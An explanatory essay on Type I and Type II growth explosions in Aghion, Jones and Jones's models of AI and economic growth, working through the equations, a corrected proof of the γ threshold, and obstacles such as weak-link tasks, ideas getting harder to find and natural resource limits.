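# Type I and Type II growth singularities in Aghion, Jones and Jones's AI growth models

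## What the two types of growth explosion are

A growth explosion is a hypothetical scenario in which the economy's growth rate keeps rising, instead of staying roughly constant as it did in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Economists who study artificial intelligence distinguish two types. In a Type I explosion, growth accelerates forever but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite by some particular date. The terms come from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 working paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones that became a book chapter in 2019. Most of the chapter is about how growth changes as machines take over more of the work of producing goods and doing research, and it discusses the two types as extreme cases.

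Aghion and colleagues wanted to clarify the phrase "technological singularity". Writers who used it often named a date a few decades away, but they disagreed about what would happen then. Some meant the start of ever faster growth (Type I), and others meant a true infinity (Type II). The chapter tentatively places the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected the singularity around 2045, in the first group and the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge in the second. This seems right for Kurzweil, at least about the infinity, because Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called discussions of infinity irrelevant and compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary that is hard to see past. Vinge's place is less certain. Vinge's 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*, describes "an exponential runaway" and a point "where our old models must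 be discarded". This could describe either type, although exponential growth in the literal sense doesn't meet either definition.

### The parts of a growth model

Output, Y, is everything the economy produces in a year. Capital, K, is its stock of machines, buildings and computers. If people save and invest a share s of output, and a share δ of the capital wears out each year, then capital changes by

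dK/dt = sY − δK.

A is the stock of ideas, or knowledge, that determines how much a given amount of capital and labour can produce. Economists also call A productivity.

Production consists of tasks. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, labour does each task until somebody automates it, and capital can do it afterwards. How much the tasks yield together depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With X_i for the amount of task i, the model combines them as

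Y = A (∫ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with an elasticity of 1/(1−ρ).

When the elasticity is below 1 (ρ is negative), the scarcest tasks limit total output, however abundant the others become. When it is above 1, abundant tasks can replace scarce ones. At exactly 1, the formula becomes a Cobb-Douglas production function, Y = AK^αL^(1−α), where L is labour and α is the automated share of tasks. If all tasks are automated, α is 1, labour drops out, and Y = AK.

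### The definitions, and an equation that blows up

In a Type I growth explosion, as Aghion and colleagues define it, "growth rates increase without bound but remain finite at any point in time". The growth rate eventually passes any given level, but neither it nor output is infinite on any date. In a Type II growth explosion, "infinite output is achieved in finite time". Output passes every finite level before some date t*, so its graph has a vertical asymptote at t*, which mathematicians call a singularity. The growth rate also rises without bound as t* approaches, so a rising growth rate alone does not distinguish the two types. Popular usage blurs this distinction. For example, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains the mathematical term as a growth rate that goes to infinity, which would cover both types.

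The simplest route to a Type II explosion is a stock of ideas that feeds on itself:

dA/dt = cA^(1+φ).

Here c sets the pace of growth, and φ (phi) is the exponent on A in the production of new ideas. The lower φ is, the faster ideas get harder to find as A grows. The extra 1 in the exponent comes from the researchers. If machines do the research and their number grows in proportion to A, they add one power of A to the φ that comes from existing knowledge.

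Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, cA^φ. With φ at zero this is constant, and A grows exponentially. With φ below zero, growth slows as A rises. With φ above zero each gain in A speeds up the next one, and to see where that leads one can collect the A terms on one side, A^(−1−φ) dA = c dt, and integrate from time 0, when A equals A0:

A(t) = (A0^(−φ) − cφt)^(−1/φ).

The bracket shrinks at a steady pace and reaches zero at

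t* = 1/(cφA0^φ).

Since A is the bracket raised to a negative power, A is infinite at that moment. Every positive φ produces such a date, though it may be distant. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out the special case where c and A0 are 1 and φ is 1/n, and found the singularity at t = n. An exponent of 2 puts the singularity at time 1, and an exponent of 1.01 puts it at time 100.

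### Two economies, a century long

If c = 0.02, φ = 0.5 and A0 = 1, the formula implies that A becomes infinite at year 100. If a fixed workforce turns ideas into goods, output is proportional to A, so both grow at a rate of 0.02/(1 − t/100) in year t, starting at 2% a year.

For a Type I path, suppose machines make all the goods, so that Y = AK, and A grows at 2% a year. Output then grows at the growth rate of A plus sA − δ, where s is the saving rate and δ is the depreciation rate. If A starts at 0.25, s is 20% and δ is 5%, growth starts at 2% (2 + 5 − 5). But sA grows exponentially, so output follows a double exponential, the standard example of Type I.

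| Year | Type I: growth | Type I: output | Type II: growth | Type II: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 10.6% | 16 | 4% | 4 |
| 90 | 27% | 20,000 | 20% | 100 |
| 99 | 33% | 310,000 | 200% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 34% | 430,000 | infinite | infinite |

The Type I economy grows faster for about 93 years and stays larger until about eight weeks before the Type II economy reaches infinity. Different constants would change when the Type II economy overtakes it, and with a large enough c the Type II economy would lead from the start. The type describes whether a path reaches infinity in finite time, and it does not determine which of two economies grows faster over any finite horizon.

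### Borderline cases

If growth jumped from 2% to 30% a year and stayed there, output would rise about 700-fold in 25 years, but this would be neither Type I nor Type II because the growth rate is bounded. The same is true of a growth rate that climbs towards a ceiling, as in an example from the economist Philip Trammell's *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026). In his example, robots build everything, including more robots, and better technology raises the growth rate until it equals the saving rate times the fastest feasible rate of robot reproduction. Some octopuses can reproduce at 250,000-fold a year, which Trammell takes as a loose lower bound for the robots.

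The curve Y = exp(t²) has a growth rate of 2t. This rate rises only linearly, but it eventually exceeds every level and is finite on every date, so the curve is Type I. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% might look like the approach to infinite output at a finite date, but the pattern, if continued, gives only exp(0.05t²), a similar curve.

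Ord also supplies a general test. Let dA/dt = f(A), with f always positive. Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb to infinity takes

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity.

If dA/dt = f(A), the path is singular (Type II) when the integral of 1/f(A) out to infinity is finite. Growth faster than any exponential only requires f(A)/A to go to infinity, which is a slightly weaker condition. The equation dA/dt = A log A, started above 1, meets the second condition but not the first. Its growth rate, log A, rises without limit, but the integral is log log A, which also goes to infinity, so A stays finite at every finite time. The solution is the double exponential A0^(e^t), a Type I path. Ord thinks such an equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number.

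According to Ord, Kurzweil favoured the form A log A because it has no asymptote. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil gives the solution for powers of A above 1, which reaches infinity in finite time, and remarks that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine. But squaring the logarithm, which gives A(log A)², is enough to make the growth Type II.

The equation dA/dt = e^A also produces Type II growth. Starting from zero, A equals −log(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1 but is only about 14 at t = 0.999999. Close to t = 1, it is smaller than any hyperbola that becomes infinite at the same time. Type II growth is usually illustrated with hyperbolic growth but isn't limited to it, so Ord uses the broader term "singular growth".

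These equations all treat feedback as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds, with one system helping to build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some positive minimum, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however fast the additions grow. For example, dA/dt = A² gives a hyperbola in continuous time but roughly a double exponential in equal steps. A singularity requires rounds that shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, and additions whose sum has no limit. The additions don't need to grow, because adding one unit in each of infinitely many rounds already gives an infinite total.

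Ord illustrates this with a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which digital researchers double the speed of computers and thereby their own. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so their speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord doubts that generation times can get anywhere near zero, and so regards super-exponential growth without a singularity as the default. His doubt is a substantial reason not to infer a Type II singularity from a differential equation alone.

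### What the infinity means

Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes in a literal infinity. A singularity is usually interpreted as it is in physics, as the point where an equation stops describing the system and something it left out becomes dominant. The model can still be useful before that point. Exponential curves often describe the early part of a process that later levels off, and a hyperbola might similarly fit a short period that covers a very large range of output.

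World population is the textbook case of Type II growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population data, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues recalled this prediction a month before that date in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which studies a randomised version of the equation for A above. The date has now passed and the population is still finite. On this reading, the model must fail by t*. A Type I path would presumably break down too, since no physical process speeds up forever, but its equation doesn't give a date by which that must happen.

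### Which output?

Both definitions assume a single number that can go to infinity, and whether growth counts as an explosion can depend on which number is used. If A follows a double exponential, it has a Type I explosion, but its logarithm grows at a constant rate. A Type II explosion is still a Type II explosion on a logarithmic scale, Ord observes, because the logarithm of a quantity without limit also has no limit. Other changes of scale remove the infinity. For example, a machine's average time between failures can go to infinity at the moment when its share of correct answers reaches 100%.

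Economic growth is usually measured by the growth rate of real GDP, which is an average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) gives an example in which this average ends up lower after full automation. At first there is only one good, and its production grows by 2% a year. Then a technical advance automates everything and makes a second good possible. People's demand for the first good levels off, while each extra unit of the second is worth as much to them as the last. For 14 years productivity in both grows by 30% a year, and nearly all the gains go into the second good, until the first accounts for only 1/67 of spending. After that, productivity in the first good doubles every year, while productivity in the second stays constant. GDP growth is now 100%/67, or about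 1.5% a year. Without the second good, measured growth would have been 100%, but everyone would have been worse off.

This example only scales growth down by a constant factor, so an explosion in the first good would still show up in GDP as an explosion of the same type. Trammell's 2026 essay gives a stronger example. Each good in an endless series goes through its own Type II singularity, at which it becomes free and unlimited, but people can enjoy only a limited amount of it. Spending moves on to goods that are still scarce, and measured GDP grows at a constant rate throughout, with neither type of explosion.

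Charles Jones, who co-wrote the original chapter, has since worked on this problem too. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) give an example in which food productivity grows by 5% a year and string quartets, invented later, improve by 1% a year. GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%, although people are better off with the quartets than without them. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2023) attributes the steady GDP growth of the past to a constant flow of new goods.

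How much this matters for AI is disputed. Jess Riedel, replying to the 2025 post, argued that the example's result depends entirely on the shape of people's preferences, and that automation gives no special reason to expect a new good of that kind to appear at the same time. Trammell answered that the timing need not be a coincidence, because the technology that automates existing production may also make the new goods possible. But Trammell would be surprised if this effect alone outweighed the boost from automation, and notes that fast-improving new goods would raise measured growth.

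## When each type occurs

Aghion and colleagues describe four examples of how AI could cause a growth explosion. The examples differ in which tasks machines can do and whether economic growth feeds back into research. Without that feedback, even an economy where machines make all the goods has only a Type I explosion. Type II growth is possible when the feedback is present, sometimes while people still do much of the work.

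### Machines make all the goods

Suppose that from some date on machines can do every task in the production of goods, so that Y = AK, while A, the stock of ideas, grows at a steady rate g for reasons outside the model. This is the Type I economy from the earlier table, whose output grows at

g + sA − δ.

The term g is the growth rate of A, and sA − δ is the growth rate of capital, found by dividing dK/dt = sY − δK by K and substituting A for Y/K. Growth rises without limit as A increases, but it is finite at every date because A is finite.

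A Type I explosion doesn't require a steady g. Trammell (2023) pointed out in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, a public evaluation commissioned by the Unjournal, that A only has to rise without limit, even if it does so more and more slowly. For example, if a fixed number of human researchers produce ideas at the rate dA/dt = cA^(−2), A grows roughly with the cube root of time. Its growth rate falls towards zero, but sA eventually passes every level, so output still has a Type I explosion.

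The formula also assumes that people save a constant share of output, an assumption criticised by Seth Benzell, the Unjournal's other evaluator. In some of his models, young people save out of their wages and old people spend, so automation that shifts income from wages to capital reduces saving, sometimes by enough to make later generations poorer. Aghion and colleagues replied that they agreed with all of the evaluators' points.

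*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that lower saving would stop the acceleration. When Y = AK, the return on capital rises with A. People will then save enough for consumption to follow a double exponential as well, unless they become ever less willing to postpone consumption for a higher return as they get richer. This argument applies to savers who plan for the distant future, so it doesn't fully address Benzell's model, in which savers retire and spend what they have.

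### Machines do all the research

The second example reverses the roles. People make all the goods, so Y = AL, and machines do every research task:

dA/dt = KA^φ

dK/dt = sLA − δK.

This gives a Type II explosion if φ is positive. If K kept pace with A, the first equation would become dA/dt = A^(1+φ), which reaches infinity in finite time for any positive φ. K eventually grows more slowly than A, but Aghion and colleagues show that the explosion still occurs. They ignore depreciation and set sL to 1. The growth rate of A is then KA^(φ−1) and the growth rate of K is A/K, and their product is A^φ. Since A eventually grows faster than K, the square of A's growth rate must exceed this product, so A's growth rate must exceed A^(φ/2). A growth rate that rises at least as fast as a positive power of A is enough for a Type II explosion.

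For φ = 1, an exact solution is K = 2/(T − t) and A = 2/(T − t)². If T is 100 years, output initially grows at 2% a year and capital at 1%, and both growth rates go to infinity in year 100. People make all the goods throughout.

At φ = 0 the same equations give exponential growth, and when φ is negative, growth slows down. The example also assumes that twice as many machines produce ideas twice as fast. If research is hard to do in parallel, K needs an exponent below 1 in the first equation. According to Trammell and Korinek, a singularity then requires φ to exceed 1 minus that exponent, so an exponent of 0.8 would require a φ above 0.2.

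### Machines do part of both

The third example is the most surprising, because it produces infinite output without complete automation of anything. Its equations are

Y = A^σ K^α L^(1−α)

dA/dt = cK^β A^φ.

Machines do a share α of the goods tasks and a share β of the research tasks. The exponent σ measures how strongly ideas raise output, and the constant c reflects a fixed number of human researchers. The parameter φ is below 1. Both equations are Cobb-Douglas. This matters because, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, the tasks left to people would eventually hold growth back.

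Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback between ideas and capital, which Aghion and colleagues call γ (gamma):

γ = σ/(1−α) × β/(1−φ).

The first fraction is the percentage by which capital eventually rises when A rises by 1%. It accounts for the extra output, and hence investment, that the new capital makes possible. The second fraction is the percentage by which ideas eventually rise when capital rises by 1%. If α, β and φ are all 1/2, γ equals 2σ. With σ = 1, a 1% rise in ideas leads to 2% more capital, which leads to 2% more ideas, so each trip around the loop doubles the effect. Growth is Type II if γ is above 1, which for these values of α, β and φ means σ above 1/2.

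Trammell and Korinek reach the same threshold by assuming that capital stays proportional to output. During an explosion, capital falls behind output because it is built from past output. The threshold is correct, but it needs a proof that doesn't use this assumption.

### The faulty proof and its repairs

The proof in the published chapter is wrong. To extend their argument from the second example, Aghion and colleagues multiplied the growth rates of A and K, replaced each K with an A through a series of inequalities, and concluded that the square of A's growth rate exceeds A^(γ−1). But in the last step the exponents add up to σ + α + β + φ − 3, not γ − 1. With α, β and φ at 1/2 and σ at 1, γ − 1 is 1 but the correct sum is −0.5. The lower bound on A's growth rate then shrinks as A rises, so the inequality doesn't prove that an explosion occurs.

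Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof, so the result stands. The proof was not short, and Charles Jones suspected that a cleaner one existed. He later used the question to test AI models. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026), dated 2 January 2026, includes the answer that OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro gave on 13 December 2025, along with Jones's comment, "I wish I'd come up with this myself back in 2017!" The prompt had already given the threshold, so the model supplied only the proof.

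The proof begins by replacing capital and ideas with powers of themselves:

k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ).

This removes each variable from its own equation. For capital, dk/dt equals (1−α)K^(−α) times dK/dt, and the K^(−α) cancels the K^α in the production function. Leaving depreciation aside for now, the system becomes

dk/dt = c₁a^n, with n = σ/(1−φ)

da/dt = c₂k^m, with m = β/(1−α),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Each variable now grows only because of the other, and m times n is γ.

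The next step is to write k in terms of a. Dividing the first equation by the second gives k^m dk = (c₁/c₂)a^n da. (ChatGPT's version takes a slightly longer route to the same relation.) Integrating both sides shows that k^(m+1) eventually becomes proportional to a^(n+1). Putting this into the equation for a gives, for large a,

da/dt ≈ Ca^η, with η = m(n+1)/(m+1).

The time that a takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/(Ca^η), which is finite only if η is above 1. That requires m(n+1) > m+1, which simplifies to mn > 1, or γ > 1. When a becomes infinite, so do A, K and output.

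Depreciation adds a term, −(1−α)δk, to the equation for k. At worst this holds k near the level at which investment only replaces worn-out capital, and that level is proportional to a^n. Then da/dt is proportional to a^(mn), or a^γ, so a still reaches infinity in finite time only if γ is above 1. Depreciation can therefore delay the singularity but can't change the threshold. Jones's document covers this point in a short remark rather than a full proof.

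If γ is exactly 1, η is also 1, and growth is exponential. Depreciation lowers the growth rate. If the number of human researchers grows steadily, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at any given time, so this borderline case becomes Type I. If γ is below 1, output grows only as a power of time, and its growth rate falls towards zero unless the population grows.

To compare the three cases, let α, β and φ be 1/2 again, ignore depreciation, and start each economy on its long-run path with output growing at 2% a year. With σ = 1, γ is 2 and output is proportional to 1/(350 − t)^7. Growth reaches 10% in year 280 and becomes infinite in year 350. With σ = 1/2, growth stays at 2% forever. With σ = 1/4, output is proportional to (250 + t)^5, and growth has fallen to 1% by year 250. An economy well above the threshold can therefore grow at fairly ordinary rates for a couple of centuries.

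### How much automation is enough

The share of goods tasks that must be automated for a Type II explosion depends on how much of research machines do and on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The table gives the required share of goods tasks when σ is 1.

| Automated share of research | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0 | φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | above 80% | above 90% | above 97% |
| 50% | above 0% | above 50% | above 83% |
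| 100% | any share, even none | above 0% | above 67% |

In a Cobb-Douglas economy, α is also capital's share of income, which Trammell and Korinek put at 33% before full automation. If φ is −2 and α is one third, γ would be only 0.5 even if research were completely automated. A Type II explosion through partial automation may therefore still require machines to do most of the work.

The second example is the special case of this model in which α is 0 and β and σ are 1. There, γ is 1/(1−φ), which is above 1 whenever φ is positive. As α approaches 1, the fraction σ/(1−α) grows without limit, so any positive β is enough for a Type II explosion, however low φ is. The model reduces to the first example, with its Type I explosion, only if β is zero, which means that machines contribute nothing to research.

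An AI that could do all human work would automate both goods production and research, so the third example implies that it would cause a Type II explosion no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the Unjournal evaluation, Trammell wrote that this could have been the chapter's headline result but was "not even quite stated, let alone emphasized". Trammell also found the choice of examples unsystematic. One omission was an economy in which technological progress itself automates research. Growth in such an economy is explosive for some parameter values. Trammell still rated the chapter 92 out of 100, and thought its authors may have held back because they expected economists to react badly to models in which machines fully replace labour.

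The criticism is fair, since the result follows directly from the formula for γ. The result also makes φ less decisive than the second example suggests. If the production of goods is fully automated, a low φ delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it. Suppose α and σ are 1, β is 0.5 and φ is −2. In the long run, the growth rate of capital is proportional to the eighth root of K, so capital has to grow 256-fold for its growth rate to double. If the growth rate starts at 30% a year and nothing depreciates, it takes about 13 years to double for the first time. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so capital becomes infinite after about 27 years.

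But "always" holds only within this family of models, in which more capital speeds up research without limit. Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* discusses the possibility of a maximum rate at which anyone can improve the production of a given good. Perhaps no research team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Full automation would then lead at most to double-exponential growth, which is Type I. Trammell and Korinek reach the same conclusion for any constant limit on the rate of technological progress.

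### An AI that improves itself

In the first three examples A raises productivity in cognitive tasks as well as physical ones, so superhuman machine intelligence would come about as a by-product of the explosion. Many futurists expect the reverse order, in which an AI first makes itself vastly more intelligent and then transforms the economy. The chapter's fourth example models this by splitting productivity into a cognitive part, C, and a physical part, P. The AI works on itself, and its progress follows

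dC/dt = C^(1+ω).

If ω (omega) is positive, C becomes infinite in finite time. Output does too if the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical tasks is 1 or more. Aghion and colleagues think it uncontroversial that physical tasks are essential, which means the elasticity is below 1. The direct effect on output could then be modest. For example, if half of all tasks are physical, all tasks start at the same level and the elasticity is 1/2, infinite cognitive productivity only doubles output.

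For output to explode, the AI would then have to make physical work vastly more productive as well. Aghion and colleagues suppose that

dP/dt = C^ν F(K, L),

where F is the contribution of capital and labour to this research and ν (nu) measures how much intelligence speeds it up. They conclude that P explodes along with C for any positive ν, and that infinite output follows directly.

This conclusion needs a stronger condition. If C becomes infinite at a date t*, it grows like (t* − t)^(−1/ω) shortly before then. If F stays finite, P becomes infinite at t* only if ν ≥ ω. Suppose ω = 1, ν = 1/2, and C and F start at 1, with F constant. C and the rate at which P improves both become infinite at t = 1, but P has gained only 2 units in total by then. Output could become infinite only if the AI continued with infinite intelligence after t = 1, where the equation for C no longer has a solution.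 Aghion and colleagues also mention that P might have a fixed physical maximum, in which case output would stay finite at every date, however intelligent the AI became.

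## What could prevent an explosion

Tasks that machines can't do at all limit output just as the physical tasks in the last example do. Aghion and colleagues treat them as the first of several obstacles to a growth explosion. Some of these obstacles rule out only a Type II explosion, and one rules out only a Type I explosion.

### Tasks that only people can do

Economists call an essential task that holds back total output a weak link. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/2, so that ρ = −1. The production function is then

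Y = A / ∫ (1/X_i) di.

A task with unlimited output adds nothing to the integral. If machines make output unlimited in half of all tasks and output in the other tasks doesn't change, the integral halves and total output doubles. Unlimited output in 90% of tasks increases total output only tenfold, and in 99% of tasks only 100-fold.

The bottleneck is weaker if people move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. With 99% of tasks automated, each remaining task could have 100 times as many workers, and output would rise 10,000-fold. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI, can be run with free movement or with none. According to its documentation, free movement may give an aggressive estimate. The table shows the factor by which output rises in each case, if people did all the tasks at first.

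| Tasks with unlimited output | Elasticity 1/2, workers stay | Elasticity 1/2, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

The elasticity of 0.3 is the baseline in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). They rely on estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The elasticity between tasks should be lower, because firms can also replace labour with capital by automating more tasks. They also cite computers, whose share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. An elasticity below 1 predicts such a fall. But this evidence comes from an economy in which people still did much of the work, and it doesn't show how many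 tasks people will keep doing.

If people must always do some of the goods tasks, capital accumulation alone can't cause an explosion of either type. But a Type II explosion is still possible if machines do all the research, as in the second example of the previous section, so preventing one requires a weak link in research too. A weak link in research alone doesn't prevent a Type I explosion if machines make all the goods, because a Type I explosion then only requires A to keep rising without limit.

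### Automation that continues forever

The share of tasks that people do might also shrink forever without reaching zero. Aghion and colleagues modelled this case by combining automation with Baumol's cost disease. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to take a falling share of spending, while slower industries take a rising share. In the model, automated tasks become cheap as capital accumulates. With an elasticity below 1, people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, so spending shifts to the tasks that still need labour.

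For ρ = −1, with capital and labour spread evenly over their tasks, output is

Y = A / (α²/K + (1−α)²/L),

where α is again the automated share of goods tasks. The ratio of capital's income to labour's income is (α/(1−α))² × L/K. Automation raises this ratio and capital accumulation lowers it. Aghion and colleagues left open which force would win if automation responded to economic incentives. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a model in which machines improve as data accumulate, automation spreads fast enough to raise capital's share even though tasks are hard to substitute.

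Now suppose that firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks each year. The number of human tasks falls by 1% a year and the labour available for each remaining one rises by 1%, so L/(1−α)² grows by 2% a year. In the long run, capital and output also grow by 2% a year, with the workforce and A constant. With A equal to 1, a saving rate of 20% and 5% of capital wearing out each year, capital's share of income settles at (2% + 5%)/20%, or 35%. Workers receive the other 65%, although they eventually do almost none of the tasks.

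Trammell calls this model "a brilliant insight" because it reconciles two centuries of automation with roughly steady growth. The model is also a serious argument that AI could automate most present work without causing an explosion. By the same arithmetic, if ρ is −1 in research too, automating 1% of the remaining research tasks each year makes A grow by 2%/(1−φ) a year, even with a fixed number of researchers.

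If A also grew by 1% a year, output growth would settle at 3%, and labour's share would rise towards 100%. The model allows growth to keep accelerating, but only if automation speeds up. In one of the chapter's simulations, A grows by 2% a year and automation proceeds just fast enough to keep capital's share constant. Output growth then rises at an increasing rate.

### When labour stops being scarce

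Steady growth also requires capital to keep up with automation. In the example above, capital can grow by at most sA − δ = 20% − 5% = 15% a year. If firms automate more than 7.5% of the remaining tasks each year, L/(1−α)² grows faster than capital can. Capital becomes the scarce input, its share of income approaches 100%, and the economy behaves like Y = AK. This exception appears in a footnote to the chapter, credited to the economist Pascual Restrepo.

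Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, found a similar threshold for people who choose how much to save. With their parameter values, the threshold is automating 9% of the remaining tasks a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still rise, but more slowly than output, so labour's share goes to zero. (Korinek and Suh state that it goes to one, but their wage formula implies zero.) Above 18%, there are eventually too many people for the remaining human tasks. Some of them return to tasks that machines can do, so an extra worker is then worth no more than an extra machine.

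If one unit of capital does as much of a task as one unit of labour, this last change occurs when the automated share of tasks exceeds K/(K + L), whatever the elasticity. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the threshold is 91%. Above it, output is A(K + L), the same as if machines could do every task.

Human tasks don't rule out an explosion if they disappear quickly enough. A constant A would still give only steady growth, at 15% a year in the example, but a rising A would give a Type I explosion. One burst of automation isn't enough. In another of Korinek and Suh's simulations, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail unautomated. Wages collapse at first, but capital catches up, and labour is scarce again by about year nine.

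Trammell and Korinek doubt that any tasks will stay with people for purely economic reasons. If machines that can do all human work are possible at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth building. New kinds of jobs wouldn't change this, because people have a finite set of abilities and machines with all of them could do the new jobs too. The stronger case for permanent weak links is therefore Korinek and Suh's suggestion that societies may want human priests, judges and lawmakers even when machines could do the work. But growth might still not speed up much until nearly everything else was automated, since Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that faster growth requires the automation of "the vast majority of the weak links".

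### Ideas that get harder to find

Aghion and colleagues give two reasons why φ may be low. One is the burden of knowledge, which means that researchers have to learn more and more before they can add anything. An AI that could absorb far more than a person might escape this problem. The other is that researchers may find the easiest ideas first, like people fishing out a pond. Better researchers would find ideas faster, but they would not change which ideas there are to find.

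Economists can estimate the return to research, which is the percentage by which productivity eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. If new ideas depend on research effort raised to a power λ, the return is λ/(1−φ). If machines do all the research and people make all the goods, this return replaces γ, so growth explodes only if the return is above 1.

Over long periods, productivity growth divided by the growth of research effort gives an estimate of the return. Trammell and Korinek review several:

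- For the whole economy, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found a return of about 1/3.
- Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu found about 3/5 after allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability as research employed a larger share of the population.
- In semiconductors, the research workforce grew only a fifth as fast as chip efficiency, which implies a return of about 5.
- In AI software, the computation needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year, while the number of researchers has grown a little more slowly than efficiency. This implies a return above 1.

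The economy-wide estimates suggest that automating research alone would not cause an explosion. The two industry estimates suggest that it might, if progress in chips or software could drive growth in the rest of the economy. But these estimates attribute all of an industry's progress to its own researchers, and some of it may have come from other industries. Software progress may also have depended on more computing power.

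AI researchers might have a higher return than the people in these data. Developers could copy the most capable system, so average ability wouldn't have to fall as research expanded. They could also use extra resources to build larger systems, whereas human research can only add more people. A large system might notice combinations of ideas that no person could hold in mind. However, if research needs data from real economic activity, a huge number of AI researchers would eventually have to wait for the economy to generate that data.

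Even with a return of 1/3, automating research could cause a large temporary acceleration. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is about the number of human researchers in the world, and the stock of chips has been doubling roughly every ten months. The extra research might also bring forward the automation of goods production.

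A low return to research therefore mainly hinders a Type II explosion through research alone. If machines did all the research and the return was 1/3, a Type II explosion could still occur under the γ condition from the previous section once machines did more than two thirds of the goods tasks. A Type I explosion through full automation of goods production doesn't need a high return.

### Natural limits

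A third obstacle is that some tasks could remain hard to improve even if a superintelligent AI did all the work. The fastest computer of 2016 was more than 100 billion times as fast as Colossus, the British code-breaking machine of 1943. Power plants have improved far less, and Carnot's theorem limits the share of heat that any engine can turn into useful work. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, output eventually depends on the tasks that are hard to improve, however productive the others become.

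Machines can partly make up for limits on productivity in essential tasks by adding capacity, for example by building more power plants instead of better ones. If productivity in these tasks has a fixed maximum and machines can do all of them, the economy behaves like Y = AK with a constant A. It could grow quickly, but its growth rate would have a ceiling, which rules out both Type I and Type II explosions. If productivity in these tasks can rise slowly without limit, a Type I explosion is still possible.

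Building more power plants takes land, materials and energy, whose supply is limited. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources account for less than 5% of income and that this share isn't clearly rising. Suppose the share stays at 5%, as it would in a Cobb-Douglas economy. Full automation of goods production then gives

Y = AK^0.95 W^0.05,

where W is the fixed supply of resources. If A grows at a steady 1% a year, output growth settles at 1%/0.05, or 20% a year. Without the resource limit, growth would rise forever, so even this small share prevents a Type I explosion. It doesn't prevent a Type II explosion if more capital also speeds up research. With fully automated research and a return of 1/3, γ would be (1/3)/0.05, or about 7, far above the threshold of 1.

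The reply depends on resources' share of income staying small. If resources are hard to replace, that share rises as everything else becomes abundant. With a return to research of 1/3, the γ condition would fail once resources took about a third of income, and the acceleration would end around then. Output would eventually grow only as fast as people or machines learned to use resources more efficiently. Automated research could make that efficiency explode only if the return to research on efficiency was above 1.

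Short-run studies usually find that energy is hard to replace, but the estimated elasticity of substitution rises over longer periods. Trammell and Korinek don't expect a hard limit to bind in the foreseeable future, and note that people use energy less than 1/5,000 as fast as sunlight supplies it to the Earth's surface. But if energy use grew 20% a year in an explosion, it would exceed that supply in about 47 years. Growth could still accelerate for a long time before reaching a limit. Trammell also argues in his evaluation that physical impossibility is a poor objection to the two types of singularity, since even constant output presumably can't last forever.

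### Profits that don't last

Firms pay for research because they can profit from a successful innovation until a better one replaces it. Economists call this replacement creative destruction. If AI makes innovations arrive faster, each one is profitable for a shorter time, so firms have less reason to invest in research. Trammell and Korinek note that in many models of this kind, capital already does all the research and growth still doesn't explode.

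The chapter's appendix applies the idea to partly automated research. Each innovation starts with the arrival of a new general technology, a step AI can speed up, and then human researchers must find a profitable use for it. A faster first step lets rivals start work on the next innovation sooner, so fewer people do research. Aghion and colleagues conclude that human research and growth both fall to zero as the first step becomes instantaneous.

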